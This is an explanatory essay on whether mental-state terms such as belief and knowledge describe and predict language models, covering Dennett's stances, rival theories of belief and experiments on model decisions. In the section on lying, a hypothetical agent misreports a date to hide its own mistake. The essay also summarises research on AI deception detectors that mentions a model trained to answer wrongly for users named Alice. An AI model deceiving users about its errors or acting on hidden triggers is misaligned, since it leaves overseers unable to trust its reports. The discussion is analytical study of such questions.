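# Which mental states usefully describe and predict trained AI systems: belief, knowledge and theory of mind

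## What does it mean to describe an AI system by mental states?

To describe an AI system by mental states is to explain or predict its behavior in terms of what it believes, knows, wants or intends. Users and engineers routinely say that a chatbot "thinks" it is still last year, a coding agent "wants" the tests to pass, or a chess program "knows" that taking the knight would lose it a rook. Large language models have made this habit harder to avoid, because they answer questions and give reasons in ordinary prose. They have also made it more contentious. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) complain that researchers debate whether such systems have beliefs without a systematic way of testing whether the word helps predict what the systems do.

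### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function built from simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called its weight. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, transforms the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. For example, given "To be or not to", a model might assign the highest probability to "be" (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*).

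During training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text, often trillions of words. The result, called a base model, continues text plausibly but follows instructions unreliably. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, and then on people's rankings of its answers, to make helpful and honest replies more likely.

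The weights normally stay fixed after training, but the context changes from one use to the next. The context is the text the model is processing, such as the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results. As the context passes through the layers, it produces temporary values called activations, which yield the probabilities for the next token. Software then picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the context and runs the network again. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. An instance is the weights running on one context, and a company may run thousands of instances at once. An agent is a model connected to software that carries out its output as actions, such as sending an email, and adds the results to the context.

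One has to study a trained model to find out whether it has beliefs. Some people infer that a model has no beliefs because it only predicts tokens, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. This inference ignores the further training, which optimises the network for more than predicting text, and it mistakes the training objective for a full account of what the system does. Rejecting the inference doesn't establish that models have beliefs.

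### Belief, desire and knowledge

Most of the states in question are propositional attitudes, which are stances that someone takes towards a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and its German translation express the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form of a propositional attitude as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. If one colleague believes that the meeting is on Tuesday, another doubts it and a third hopes so, they have different attitudes towards the same proposition.

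To believe something is to take it to be true. A belief can be mistaken, and a person can hold it without thinking about it. Credence is degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a credence of 0.25 in rain means treating rain as having a one in four chance. To desire something is to want it to be so. Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses to classify all such attitudes. A belief is supposed to fit the world and is mistaken if it doesn't, whereas the world is supposed to fit a desire. An intention goes further than a desire because it involves being set on doing something. A person can want to go out and also want to stay in, but can't sensibly intend both.

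No single mental state predicts much on its own. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off water and wants to stay dry. So anyone who attributes a belief to predict an action nearly always attributes a desire too, if only tacitly. When the prediction fails, it may be unclear which attribution was wrong.

Knowledge differs from all of them in being factive: one can know only what is so. "She believes it's on Tuesday, but it isn't" describes an ordinary error. Put "knows" in place of "believes" and the sentence contradicts itself. Seeing that something is so and remembering that it is so are factive too, while belief, credence, desire and intention are not. Truth isn't enough for knowledge either. A man who glances at a stopped clock at the one minute when it happens to be right has a true belief about the time, by luck, and most philosophers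 deny that he knows it. What has to be added to true belief is an old dispute, and the knowledge-first school holds that adding things to belief is the wrong way to understand knowledge at all. (All this concerns knowing *that* something is so. The encyclopedia entry *Knowledge and Belief* follows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in separating it from knowing *how* to do something, such as skating or tying a reef knot.)

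Knowledge is factive, meaning that only truths can be known, so two instances of an AI system can be internally identical and still differ in what they know. Suppose two instances in different offices have the same weights and the same context, which includes a message giving the date of a meeting. If the message is right in one office and wrong in the other, at most one of the instances can know the date.

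In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which persist while inactive. A sleeping person, for example, still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers expects a network to encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional ones in its weights.

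### One mistake seen from three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguished three stances, or ways of predicting what a complicated thing will do. His example was a chess computer, but an office calendar works just as well.

Suppose an AI agent keeps the calendar of a manager named Ana. A supplier writes that he will visit on Tuesday at ten. He later moves the visit to Thursday at ten by telephone, but nobody tells the agent, so it enters the visit under Tuesday. A client then asks for Thursday at ten, and the agent accepts. On Thursday at ten, the supplier and the client both arrive.

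An observer who takes the physical stance predicts what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, the observer could use the charge in every part of every chip in the data centre to predict the email that went to the client, but nobody could actually do the calculation. Dennett remarks that people mostly keep this stance for breakdowns. For example, an observer can use it to predict that the client will get no reply if the data centre loses power.

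From the design stance, the observer ignores the physics and assumes that each part does its job. The agent's software searches the inbox, the model drafts an entry, a calendar tool writes it, and a routine compares new entries with old ones. The observer can then predict that a request for Thursday will pass the check, because the slot is empty. This method works well for the software around the model but less well for the model itself, because training set the weights and no programmer has a specification of what the parts of the network are for. Dennett's article makes a similar point about the best chess programs of 1971, which he thought had already become too complex for their own designers to predict in this way.

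The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes how to predict what such a system will do. We first work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been in a position to learn, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. We then predict that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. The agent has read the supplier's message and has met nothing to contradict it, so it believes that the visit is on Tuesday and that Thursday at ten is free. It wants to accept requests that don't clash, so we predict that it will accept the client's request. The double booking is therefore a sensible act based on a false belief.

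By default, Dennett's procedure credits a system with the relevant truths that its experience has made available. To attribute a false belief, an observer has to explain how the system came to hold it, and that explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, an agent that wrongly expects a supplier on Tuesday may be right that the supplier wrote "Tuesday" and that suppliers usually know when they are coming. An observer who can explain the error this way can also say what would correct it.

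### When an attribution is useful

An observer can describe any object as having beliefs. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room, which one might describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to remain there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everybody already knew that, and the beliefs were chosen to fit it. Attributing a mental state is useful if it predicts new behaviour better than rival descriptions do, or about as well from less information.

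The calendar agent's double booking fits a false belief, but it also fits two rival descriptions. The agent may ignore clashes, or it may copy the earliest date it finds and never revise it. Further cases can distinguish between the three. If the agent believes that the supplier is coming on Tuesday, it should turn down another request for Tuesday at ten, whereas an agent that ignores clashes would accept it. If Ana forwards a note with the new date, an agent with a false belief should move the visit and write to the client, whereas one that copies the earliest date should do nothing. If it does nothing, the simpler copying rule describes the agent better than a false belief does.

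The clause about less information responds to the objection that a complete physical prediction would always be better. Dennett imagines a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. An eavesdropper from Earth hears a woman's half of a telephone call and gathers that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner and will pick up some wine. The eavesdropper predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after working out every turn and every narrowly avoided collision on the way. Anyone who has a language model's weights can make the Martian's kind of prediction by running the model on a given context and reading off the exact probabilities. But each run covers only one context, while "It believes the visit is on Tuesday" lets us predict the model's answers to thousands of phrasings of the question from a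 few words of evidence.

In any such test, the observer has to fix in advance how the supposed belief bears on behaviour. Otherwise the test could attribute beliefs to anything, even a lectern. Smolin and Wilder represent a model's belief by a single number and try to predict many different answers from it. They point out that one number can encode arbitrary behaviour if its relation to the answers may take any form. So they restrict that relation, for instance by requiring that a model with a higher degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease be more likely to choose to test for it.

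The other caution is that a single answer is weak evidence of what a model believes, even when it is the expected answer. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares several ways a model can arrive at the same prediction, including reading a record of outcomes and having researchers alter its activations directly. The predictions matched at first but later diverged. In two models of about 8 billion weights each, sixteen new observations undid the belief created by the alteration, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. An observer who saw only the initial prediction would have attributed the same belief to the models regardless of how they had arrived at it.

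A description can be useful in this sense without settling whether the system *really* has the state. In 1971 Dennett left that question open. He wrote that we could call what the chess computer has beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots", and the predictions would be the same. Ten years later he made a stronger claim, that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by attributing beliefs to it is a believer in the fullest sense. That claim is a form of interpretationism, a contested theory of what belief is, and one can run the tests without accepting it.

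Whether an AI system is conscious is a separate question. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) sets it aside when discussing belief, desire and intention, because psychologists routinely study unconscious perception and explain insect behaviour without first deciding whether insects are conscious. The same paper cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which roughly a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. *AI and World Models* (2026) blames the intentional stance for errors like this, calls them dangerous, and says that a language model contains no beliefs or feelings. The worry about users seems fair, but it is not an objection to the predictions people make by describing a model in terms of mental states. Whether those predictions are right doesn't depend on whether the model feels anything, and their success would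 not be evidence that it does.

### Two senses of "theory of mind"

Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to attribute mental states to others and anticipate what they will do. An AI system may or may not have this ability. Ana's agent would be using it if it reasoned that the client hasn't heard about the clash and will set out on Thursday unless somebody writes. *AI and World Models* is concerned with this ability when it recommends that AI systems include a theory for predicting what a user will think of their responses.

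A theory of AI minds is an observer's account of which mental states AI systems have and how those states lead to action. Such an account can apply to a system that has no theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. For example, "It believes that the visit is on Tuesday" may be an excellent description of an agent that has no notion of what anyone else believes.

### Why the choice of states matters

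Ana asks the agent when the supplier is coming, and it answers "Tuesday". Whether that is a lie depends on what the agent believes. No definition of lying is universally accepted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, but an older edition of the entry calls the philosopher Bernard Williams's definition the most commonly accepted: to lie is to assert what one believes to be false, intending to deceive the hearer about it. Some philosophers would drop the intention to deceive, according to *Lying and Deception*. Both versions require the speaker to believe the assertion is false. So the agent has made an honest mistake if it has seen only the old message, but it has lied if it has read the correction and says "Tuesday" to hide its blunder.

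This is a problem for anyone who wants to build a lie detector for AI. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that testing such a detector requires clear examples of deception, and that labelling those examples already requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly isn't fooled, that is some evidence for the simpler account. They suspect the simpler account also holds for a model that other researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, and that the model probably isn't trying to get Alice to believe anything.

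Mistaking a belief for a desire can be worse. Chalmers points out that an AI system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal, though the concept of war may be active inside the network in both cases. The remedies also differ. Ana can correct her agent's false belief by forwarding one email, but if the agent wanted her visitors to collide, the same email would only help it arrange another collision.

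## On which accounts of belief do language models have beliefs?

Ana's calendar agent acted as if it believed that the supplier was coming on Tuesday. Whether it really believed this depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that even for people. Interpretationists and dispositionalists look at what a system does or would do. Representationalists look at its internal representations, and functionalists ask whether any of its states plays the role that belief plays in a human mind. Some of the disagreement about AI also arises because one writer may be judging a bare language model and another an agent built around one.

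### Interpretationism

Dennett is an interpretationist, meaning he holds that a system really has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Donald Davidson came to this view by imagining an interpreter who has to work out what a speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes from behaviour alone. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Davidson's conclusion that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about the speaker's beliefs.

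A lot then depends on what counts as explaining behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge an explanation by whether its predictions are accurate, cover many circumstances that we can specify independently, and are easy to derive. A table of canned replies explains the behaviour of ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, better than beliefs would, because the table also predicts ELIZA's blunders.

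Language models do better on this test. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what else is true of Lu. It may answer that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. The easiest way to predict such answers is to assume that the model believes what we told it and has some general beliefs about professors of French history. The assumption helps even when the model makes things up. If it claims without evidence that Lu works at Harvard, we can expect it to put Lu's office in Cambridge. Lederman and Mahowald therefore think that interpretationists already have a case for attributing beliefs to language models. The strength of that case depends on how well such attributions predict models' behavior when tested.

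*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) responds to the objection that we don't need beliefs to explain what a language model does, because it only predicts the next word. The objection assumes that the explanation by word prediction competes with the explanation by beliefs, and that it is the better of the two. The paper questions both assumptions. The activity of a woman's brain cells explains why she opened her umbrella, but she also opened it because she believed it was raining. Predicting the word that follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic exercise, and a model might do it by reasoning. "It predicts the next word" is also true of every output a model could produce, so it doesn't help us tell which output to expect.

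They accept that the objection sometimes works. A model trained on many human descriptions of pain would describe pain whether or not it felt any, so in that case its training plausibly competes with felt pain as an explanation of what it says.

Inconsistency is a bigger problem for interpretationists, because slightly rewording a question can change a model's answer. Some failures are less damaging than they look. Models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters, so the mistake is more like misperception than bad reasoning. Their mistakes on an old riddle are harder to excuse. In the riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models kept giving this answer even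 when people changed the riddle so that the mother died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a human lapse. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", forgetting that it was Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues would still count a catastrophic pattern of errors against a model. Lederman and Mahowald likewise say that a model which contradicted itself about everything would have no beliefs on the interpretationist view.

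Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to language models, and they sketch two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a new agent with its own beliefs and desires, so agents in different conversations needn't agree. The second is that the model may have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say what it doesn't believe. The second reply is risky, because an observer who can explain any inconsistent answer as a lie can fit beliefs to any behaviour.

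### The argument from invented names

Lederman and Mahowald have another argument, which starts from language. Their opponents, who take their lead from the psychologist Alison Gopnik, think of a language model as a cultural technology like a library or a printing press. It passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own. If that is right, any meaning in its text has to come from people, just as a photocopied page refers to Shakespeare only because its author did. Lederman and Mahowald think that most new sentences from a language model are no great difficulty for this view. The model takes its words from human text, and it combines them intelligibly because the text it learned from was intelligible. Newly invented names are the difficulty, and the argument runs as follows:

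1. A language model can invent a name and produce text in which the name refers to something.
2. The name can't have got its reference from the training text, because nobody there used it for that thing.
3. The intentions of the people who trained, built, prompted or read the model don't explain the reference either.
4. On the standard theory, which comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, introducing a name takes an intention to refer to something with it.
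5. So the best explanation is that the model itself has intentions, along with beliefs and desires.

To support the first step, Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name and state true facts about the person. GPT-4 came up with "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Because other people had already referred to Robespierre, they add a case in which the model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names. Nobody could have referred to those parts before the model drew them. They don't report a trial of this task, but they infer from other experiments that models can do it.

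The third step, ruling out other people as the source of the names' meaning, takes the most argument. People rate a model's answers during its further training, but Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that a model without this training could invent names well enough too. The meaning might instead come from the builders' intentions, as it does with a thermometer's readings. One objection is that the same model would then produce meaningful names if one team built it as a chatbot, but meaningless ones if another team built it to measure the probability of sentences. They also think that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if a random word generator, rather than a user with intentions, had produced the prompt about the historical person. Nor is it enough that readers can interpret the names, since they can also make sense of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" when the wind has blown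 it into the sand, although those letters don't refer to anybody.

All this relies on intuitions about strange cases. Someone who thinks that "Shakespeare" refers to nobody when the wind produces it may well say the same of "Marion Starlight" in the reply to a random prompt. In the ordinary case there is a user, whose intention could make the name refer. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with opponents who deny that the invented names refer, and they don't claim to have shown that an account based on readers is impossible. They claim only that invented names are some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, which seems about right.

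### Dispositionalism

For a dispositionalist, to believe something is to have a certain pattern of tendencies. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, gives the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. People who believe this tend to say so when asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and think less of a friend's taste for wearing them. According to Schwitzgebel, the belief consists entirely of such tendencies, just as being an extravert consists entirely of acting and reacting the way extraverts do. It doesn't matter what kind of brain produces them. Suppose Jordan has all the tendencies but is wired differently from everyone else. We could decide not to call Jordan's state a belief, but we would soon want a word for what Jordan shares with other people who have these tendencies, and that word would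 be more useful.

These tendencies include conscious experiences, such as the feeling of revulsion. Other dispositionalists, such as Robert Stalnaker and Ruth Barcan Marcus, leave experience out and consider only how a system acts and reasons. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents have beliefs on this narrower version. By "language agents" they mean systems that keep a written record of their observations and goals and use a language model to plan from it. They think that simpler systems would also have beliefs on many versions of the account. It is less certain whether a chatbot without such a record has beliefs, because it has only verbal tendencies and a dispositionalist might also require bodily action.

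A believer also tends to give up a belief when the world shows it to be false. In *Talking about Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argues that we shouldn't credit a bare language model with beliefs in the full sense, because it has no contact with the world its words are about and so the world can't correct it.

Goldstein and Levinstein answer a similar objection, which they construct from the work of the philosopher Grace Helton. Helton argues that you believe something only if you ought to change your mind when you meet strong evidence against it, and that this requires being able to change your mind. A model may seem unable to do so because its weights stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that it can learn from its context, for instance by accepting a correction and answering differently for the rest of the conversation. They allow that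 Helton's argument may still rule out beliefs stored in the weights, since conversations don't change those.

This doesn't fully answer Shanahan, because a user's correction is only more text and may itself be false. But when a coding agent runs a program and gets an error message, the message depends on what the program does. If the agent then rewrites the faulty line, it has corrected its mistake using evidence from the world. Shanahan's objection is therefore fairly strong against a bare model but much weaker against an agent of this kind.

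Schwitzgebel's own doubt concerns consciousness. He argues that when we ask what people believe, we want to know about their inner lives as well as their behaviour, including what would surprise them, what they are silently thinking and how sure they feel. He concludes that something with no conscious experience could at best be an in-between case of a believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini disagree, partly because they use the word "belief" for a different purpose. They argue that if aliens visited us, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and still be unsure whether their minds had the right structure for consciousness.

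Schwitzgebel introduces the term "belief*" for a state that involves the behaviour and reasoning of a believer but implies nothing about conscious experience. The term suits people who only want to predict what a system will do. He expects that people will soon disagree about which AI systems are conscious, with no way to settle the matter, and will still need to talk about what the systems "think". He also suspects that they will forget the asterisk when they speak and just say "belief". A model would have the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it said so however we asked, relied on it when planning a trip, and maintained it when a user insisted on Nice. A model that switched to Nice after a little pressure would lack the belief*.

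### Representational accounts

On a representational account, to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and works as a belief does. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the conditions philosophers have set for representation with experiments on neural networks. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It learned to produce mostly legal moves, although nobody gave it the rules or described the board.

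The informational condition is that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. On Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state *s* carries the information that *p* if, given certain background conditions, P(*p* | *s*) = 1. Other philosophers require only that the state make *p* more likely, so that P(*p* | *s*) > P(*p*). Researchers look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the network's activations. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares on the Othello board as black, white or empty, and they were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

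That alone doesn't show that Othello-GPT uses the information. The activations might merely record the moves, and the probe might have learned the rules during its own training and computed the board from those moves. This is why it matters that Jerry Fodor requires a representation to affect what the system does. Li and colleagues altered the activations that seemed to encode a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Fodor also requires representations to interact roughly as common sense says beliefs do, and the evidence for this is more mixed. Othello-GPT can handle positions that no legal game could reach, which suggests that it does more than recall old games. But other researchers found that it seems to choose moves using thousands of narrow rules, and language models that have learned that A is B have often failed to infer that B is A.

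The structural condition requires the relations among representations to mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested this with GPT-3, which had learned from text alone. They showed it the names and numerical codes of various reds, and it could then match the names of blues to the right codes. In case it had memorised the codes, they also ran the experiment with the whole colour space rotated. But structure can't settle by itself what a state is about, because different things can share a structure.

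Under the teleosemantic condition, a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, usually whatever natural selection favoured it for tracking. Toads, for example, have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and toads with these states caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training plays the same role as natural selection because it preserves the weights that reduce prediction errors. They don't think it matters that mutations are random and changes to the weights are not.

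The objection that language models only predict the next word is stronger here, because training selects a network for predicting text, not for tracking the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world can help a network predict text. For example, the words of a physics textbook are easier to predict with some grasp of physics. This is plausible in general, but for any particular state, researchers still have to show that it survived training because it tracked the world and not because it tracked a habit of human writers.

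Critics also object that a model trained only on text has nothing to connect its words to things. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very clever octopus that taps the cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it. The octopus has never seen anything on the islands, so Bender and Koller think it can't understand what a catapult is. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they deny that representation requires direct contact. Cats caused people to write about cats, and that writing shaped the model. A barometer can represent a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading, because the same fall in air pressure causes both.

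They add that a capable system could form hypotheses about what lies behind its text, as scientists do about things too small to see. In a 2024 experiment, Adam Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences from a process with hidden states. The networks never had access to those states, but their activations came to encode how probable each one was, given the sequence so far. Many newer models also process images, so this objection doesn't apply to them in its original form.

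Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs. On their account, a belief also has to guide action in combination with desires, so whether models have beliefs depends partly on whether they have desires. They consider it undecided whether language models have robust dispositions to act. Coding agents provide the best evidence that they do, since these agents break a task into parts, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. But an agent's goals come from its user's prompt, and it often starts each session with no memory of the last. Training may also have given it a collection of habits instead of a coherent set of aims. It is also unclear which representations would qualify as beliefs, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025)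 proposes four standards for deciding.

A model might meet Fodor's conditions even if they turned out to be wrong about human belief. Grzankowski and colleagues say that the model would then have "F-belief", a state that is leaner than human belief but still mental. One objection is that anyone can make "models have beliefs" true by choosing an easy enough definition. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that Fodor's conditions aren't an arbitrary list and pick out a real kind of mental state. They don't support this reply well enough, but it makes clear that ascribing F-belief to a model means claiming that the model has a mental state of that kind.

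### Functionalism

Functionalists define a mental state by its role: what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. David Lewis proposed a way to get such definitions from common sense. We collect commonplace claims about the mind, such as that people usually believe what they see and tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. We then join these claims into one long sentence and replace every mental word with a variable. One small part of the result might read, "There are states X and Y such that anyone who is in X towards having coffee, and in Y towards the claim that pressing the button produces coffee, tends to press the button." Here X is wanting and Y is believing. A system has beliefs and desires if some of its states fit the whole sentence.

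Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents pass this test almost by design. They describe the agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a file of English sentences about what it has observed and what it wants, and the software passes the relevant sentences to a language model, which writes a plan for the day. One agent began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked them what activities they would like, and included their suggestions in the plan. The sentences in its file functioned as beliefs and desires, as the programmers intended.

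A bare model has no such file, so we would have to find states that play these roles among its activations. Even with an agent, a sentence in the file would not be the agent's belief if the language model acted on something that contradicted it.

The most doubtful step is deciding how much of the human role a state must play to count as a belief, which experiments on the models can't settle. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. For example, people tend to feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of what belief is, a system that revises its stored information without discomfort has no beliefs. Some functionalists take the role of belief from the scientific psychology of human beings, and by that standard AI systems may well have no beliefs. If the role is very undemanding, even a chess computer has them.

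### Starting from what chatbots do

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from the observation that chatbots answer questions and make suggestions, rather than from a theory of belief. They argue that answering a question requires knowledge, and that knowledge requires belief. Through similar steps, they conclude that systems like ChatGPT have full cognition, including understanding, beliefs, desires and intentions, which is a stronger claim than Goldstein and Levinstein's. They take no position on consciousness.

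Cappelen and Dever's argument depends on whether chatbots answer questions in a sense that requires knowledge. A museum's recorded message can answer a caller's question about opening hours without knowing anything. A natural reply is that a chatbot can also handle follow-up questions, draw conclusions and take corrections. This reply relies on the same evidence that interpretationists and dispositionalists use, so the shortcut probably doesn't remove the need to collect it.

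| Account | What belief requires | Verdict on language models | Step most open to doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | Attributing beliefs and desires explains the system's behaviour well | Yes, if their answers are consistent enough | That behaviour stays stable when the wording changes |
| Dispositionalism | A pattern of tendencies to act and reason, and for Schwitzgebel to have experiences | Yes for language agents if experience isn't required; in-between at best if it is and they have none | Whether belief requires experience |
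| Representational accounts | An internal state that represents something and guides action as a belief does | Yes to representation; undecided on belief | That the representations guide action in a stable way |
| Functionalism (Lewis) | States that fill the roles common sense gives to belief and desire | Yes for agents with a written memory; unclear for bare models | How much of the human role a state has to play |

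## Do attributed beliefs predict what a model will do?

Interpretationists credit a system with beliefs only if doing so predicts its behaviour well, but a language model may change its answer when we reword a question. To test whether this is a problem, Smolin and Wilder asked nine models about the same patient, game or piece of research in sixteen different ways, then checked whether one number, representing the model's degree of belief, could predict the answers. For the strongest models it mostly could. But other researchers have found models betting against their own forecasts and giving inconsistent probabilities, so we need to look at what each experiment measured and which models it tested.

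### Sixteen questions about one patient

One of the patients is a 70-year-old man with no high blood pressure, diabetes or history of heart disease. The model answered sixteen prompts about whether he has chronic kidney disease, all of which asked it to reason first. Three asked how likely the disease was, one as a probability between 0 and 1, one as a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among five ranges of probability. The other thirteen called for a yes-or-no decision. One asked whether to screen him. Four told the model to screen him if the probability of disease was at least a certain figure, four offered a bet on his having the disease, and four specified how much worse it would be to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

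The patients came from a US national health survey. Smolin and Wilder took a second set of cases from transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out which of them is a werewolf. The model read what one player had seen up to some point in the game and judged whether another player was a werewolf. One of its decisions was whether to vote that player out if this were the final vote. The third set consisted of social-science experiments. The model read what participants in two conditions had been shown, forecast whether the average outcome would be higher in condition A than in B, and made decisions that depended on the forecast.

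There were 500 cases of each kind. The models were Gemma 3 in three sizes (4, 12 and 27 billion weights), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. For each model, Smolin and Wilder used four-fifths of the cases to estimate how its answers to each question depend on a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1. In each remaining case, they inferred *z* from only the three judgements of probability and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred *z* from only the thirteen decisions and used it to predict the three judgements.

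### From a belief to a choice

For a yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder assume that belief and action are related as follows:

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · logit(*z*), with β > 0

Here *a* = 1 means that the model takes the action, such as screening the patient, and Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) is the chance that it does so if its degree of belief is *z*. The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is zero when *p* is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. The parameter β controls how sharply the choice responds to the belief, and α shifts the point at which the model is equally likely to act or not, which is where logit(*z*) = −α/β.

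With invented numbers, let α = 1.4 and β = 2. The switch then comes at logit(*z*) = −0.7, where *z* is about 0.33. If the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill is 0.6, logit(*z*) is about 0.41, the right-hand side of the equation is about 2.2, and the chance of screening is 90%. If its degree of belief is 0.2, the right-hand side is about −1.4 and the chance is 20%. With a much larger β, the model would almost never screen below the threshold and almost always screen above it. The stronger models in the experiment came closer to this pattern, while the weaker models' choices depended less closely on *z*.

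α and β also stand in for what the model wants. A threshold of 0.33 suits an agent that thinks missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one, while an agent that minds both mistakes equally would have a threshold of 0.5.

These two assumptions, which Smolin and Wilder take from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), keep *z* from encoding arbitrary answers. Without them, each decimal digit of *z* could stand for the answer to a different question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then *z* = 0.1101 would "predict" that the model answers yes, yes, no, yes to the first four questions, but nobody would call it a degree of belief.

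One condition is monotonicity, which requires that the chance of screening never fall as *z* rises, so β must be positive. A code hidden in the digits would break this condition, because the answers would flip back and forth as *z* rose. The other condition is sufficiency, which requires that the belief contain all the relevant information the agent uses. In the fitted model, the sixteen answers are independent of one another once *z* is fixed. If something else also influenced the agent's decisions about a patient, such as a reluctance to bet on people of his age, *z* could not capture it separately and the predictions would be less accurate.

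The same α and β must also apply to every patient. Yamin and colleagues explain that a restriction like this is necessary because, if an agent's preferences could vary freely from case to case, we could explain any choice by saying that the agent preferred it, without mentioning its beliefs about the patient's health.

### Three versions of one decision

Twelve of the thirteen decisions come in matched sets of three. In one of these sets, the model has to decide whether to:

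- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%
- accept a bet that gains two points if he has the disease and loses one if he doesn't
- screen him, given that missing the disease is twice as costly as an unnecessary screening

Let *p* be the probability that he has the disease. The bet is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive if *p* is above one third. In the version with costs, the expected cost is 2*p* without screening and 1 − *p* with it, so screening is better above the same threshold. An agent that maximises its average payoff should therefore make the same choice in all three versions. Odds of *r* to 1 give a threshold of 1/(*r* + 1). Smolin and Wilder also used odds of 4, 9 and 19 to 1, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

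These sets distinguish two kinds of inconsistency. A model that accepts the bet at 19 to 1 and declines it at 2 to 1 may be coherent, because the better odds justify the bet at a lower probability. A model that screens the patient at a threshold of 33.3% but declines the equivalent bet has responded to the wording, unless it dislikes risk.

### How well one number does

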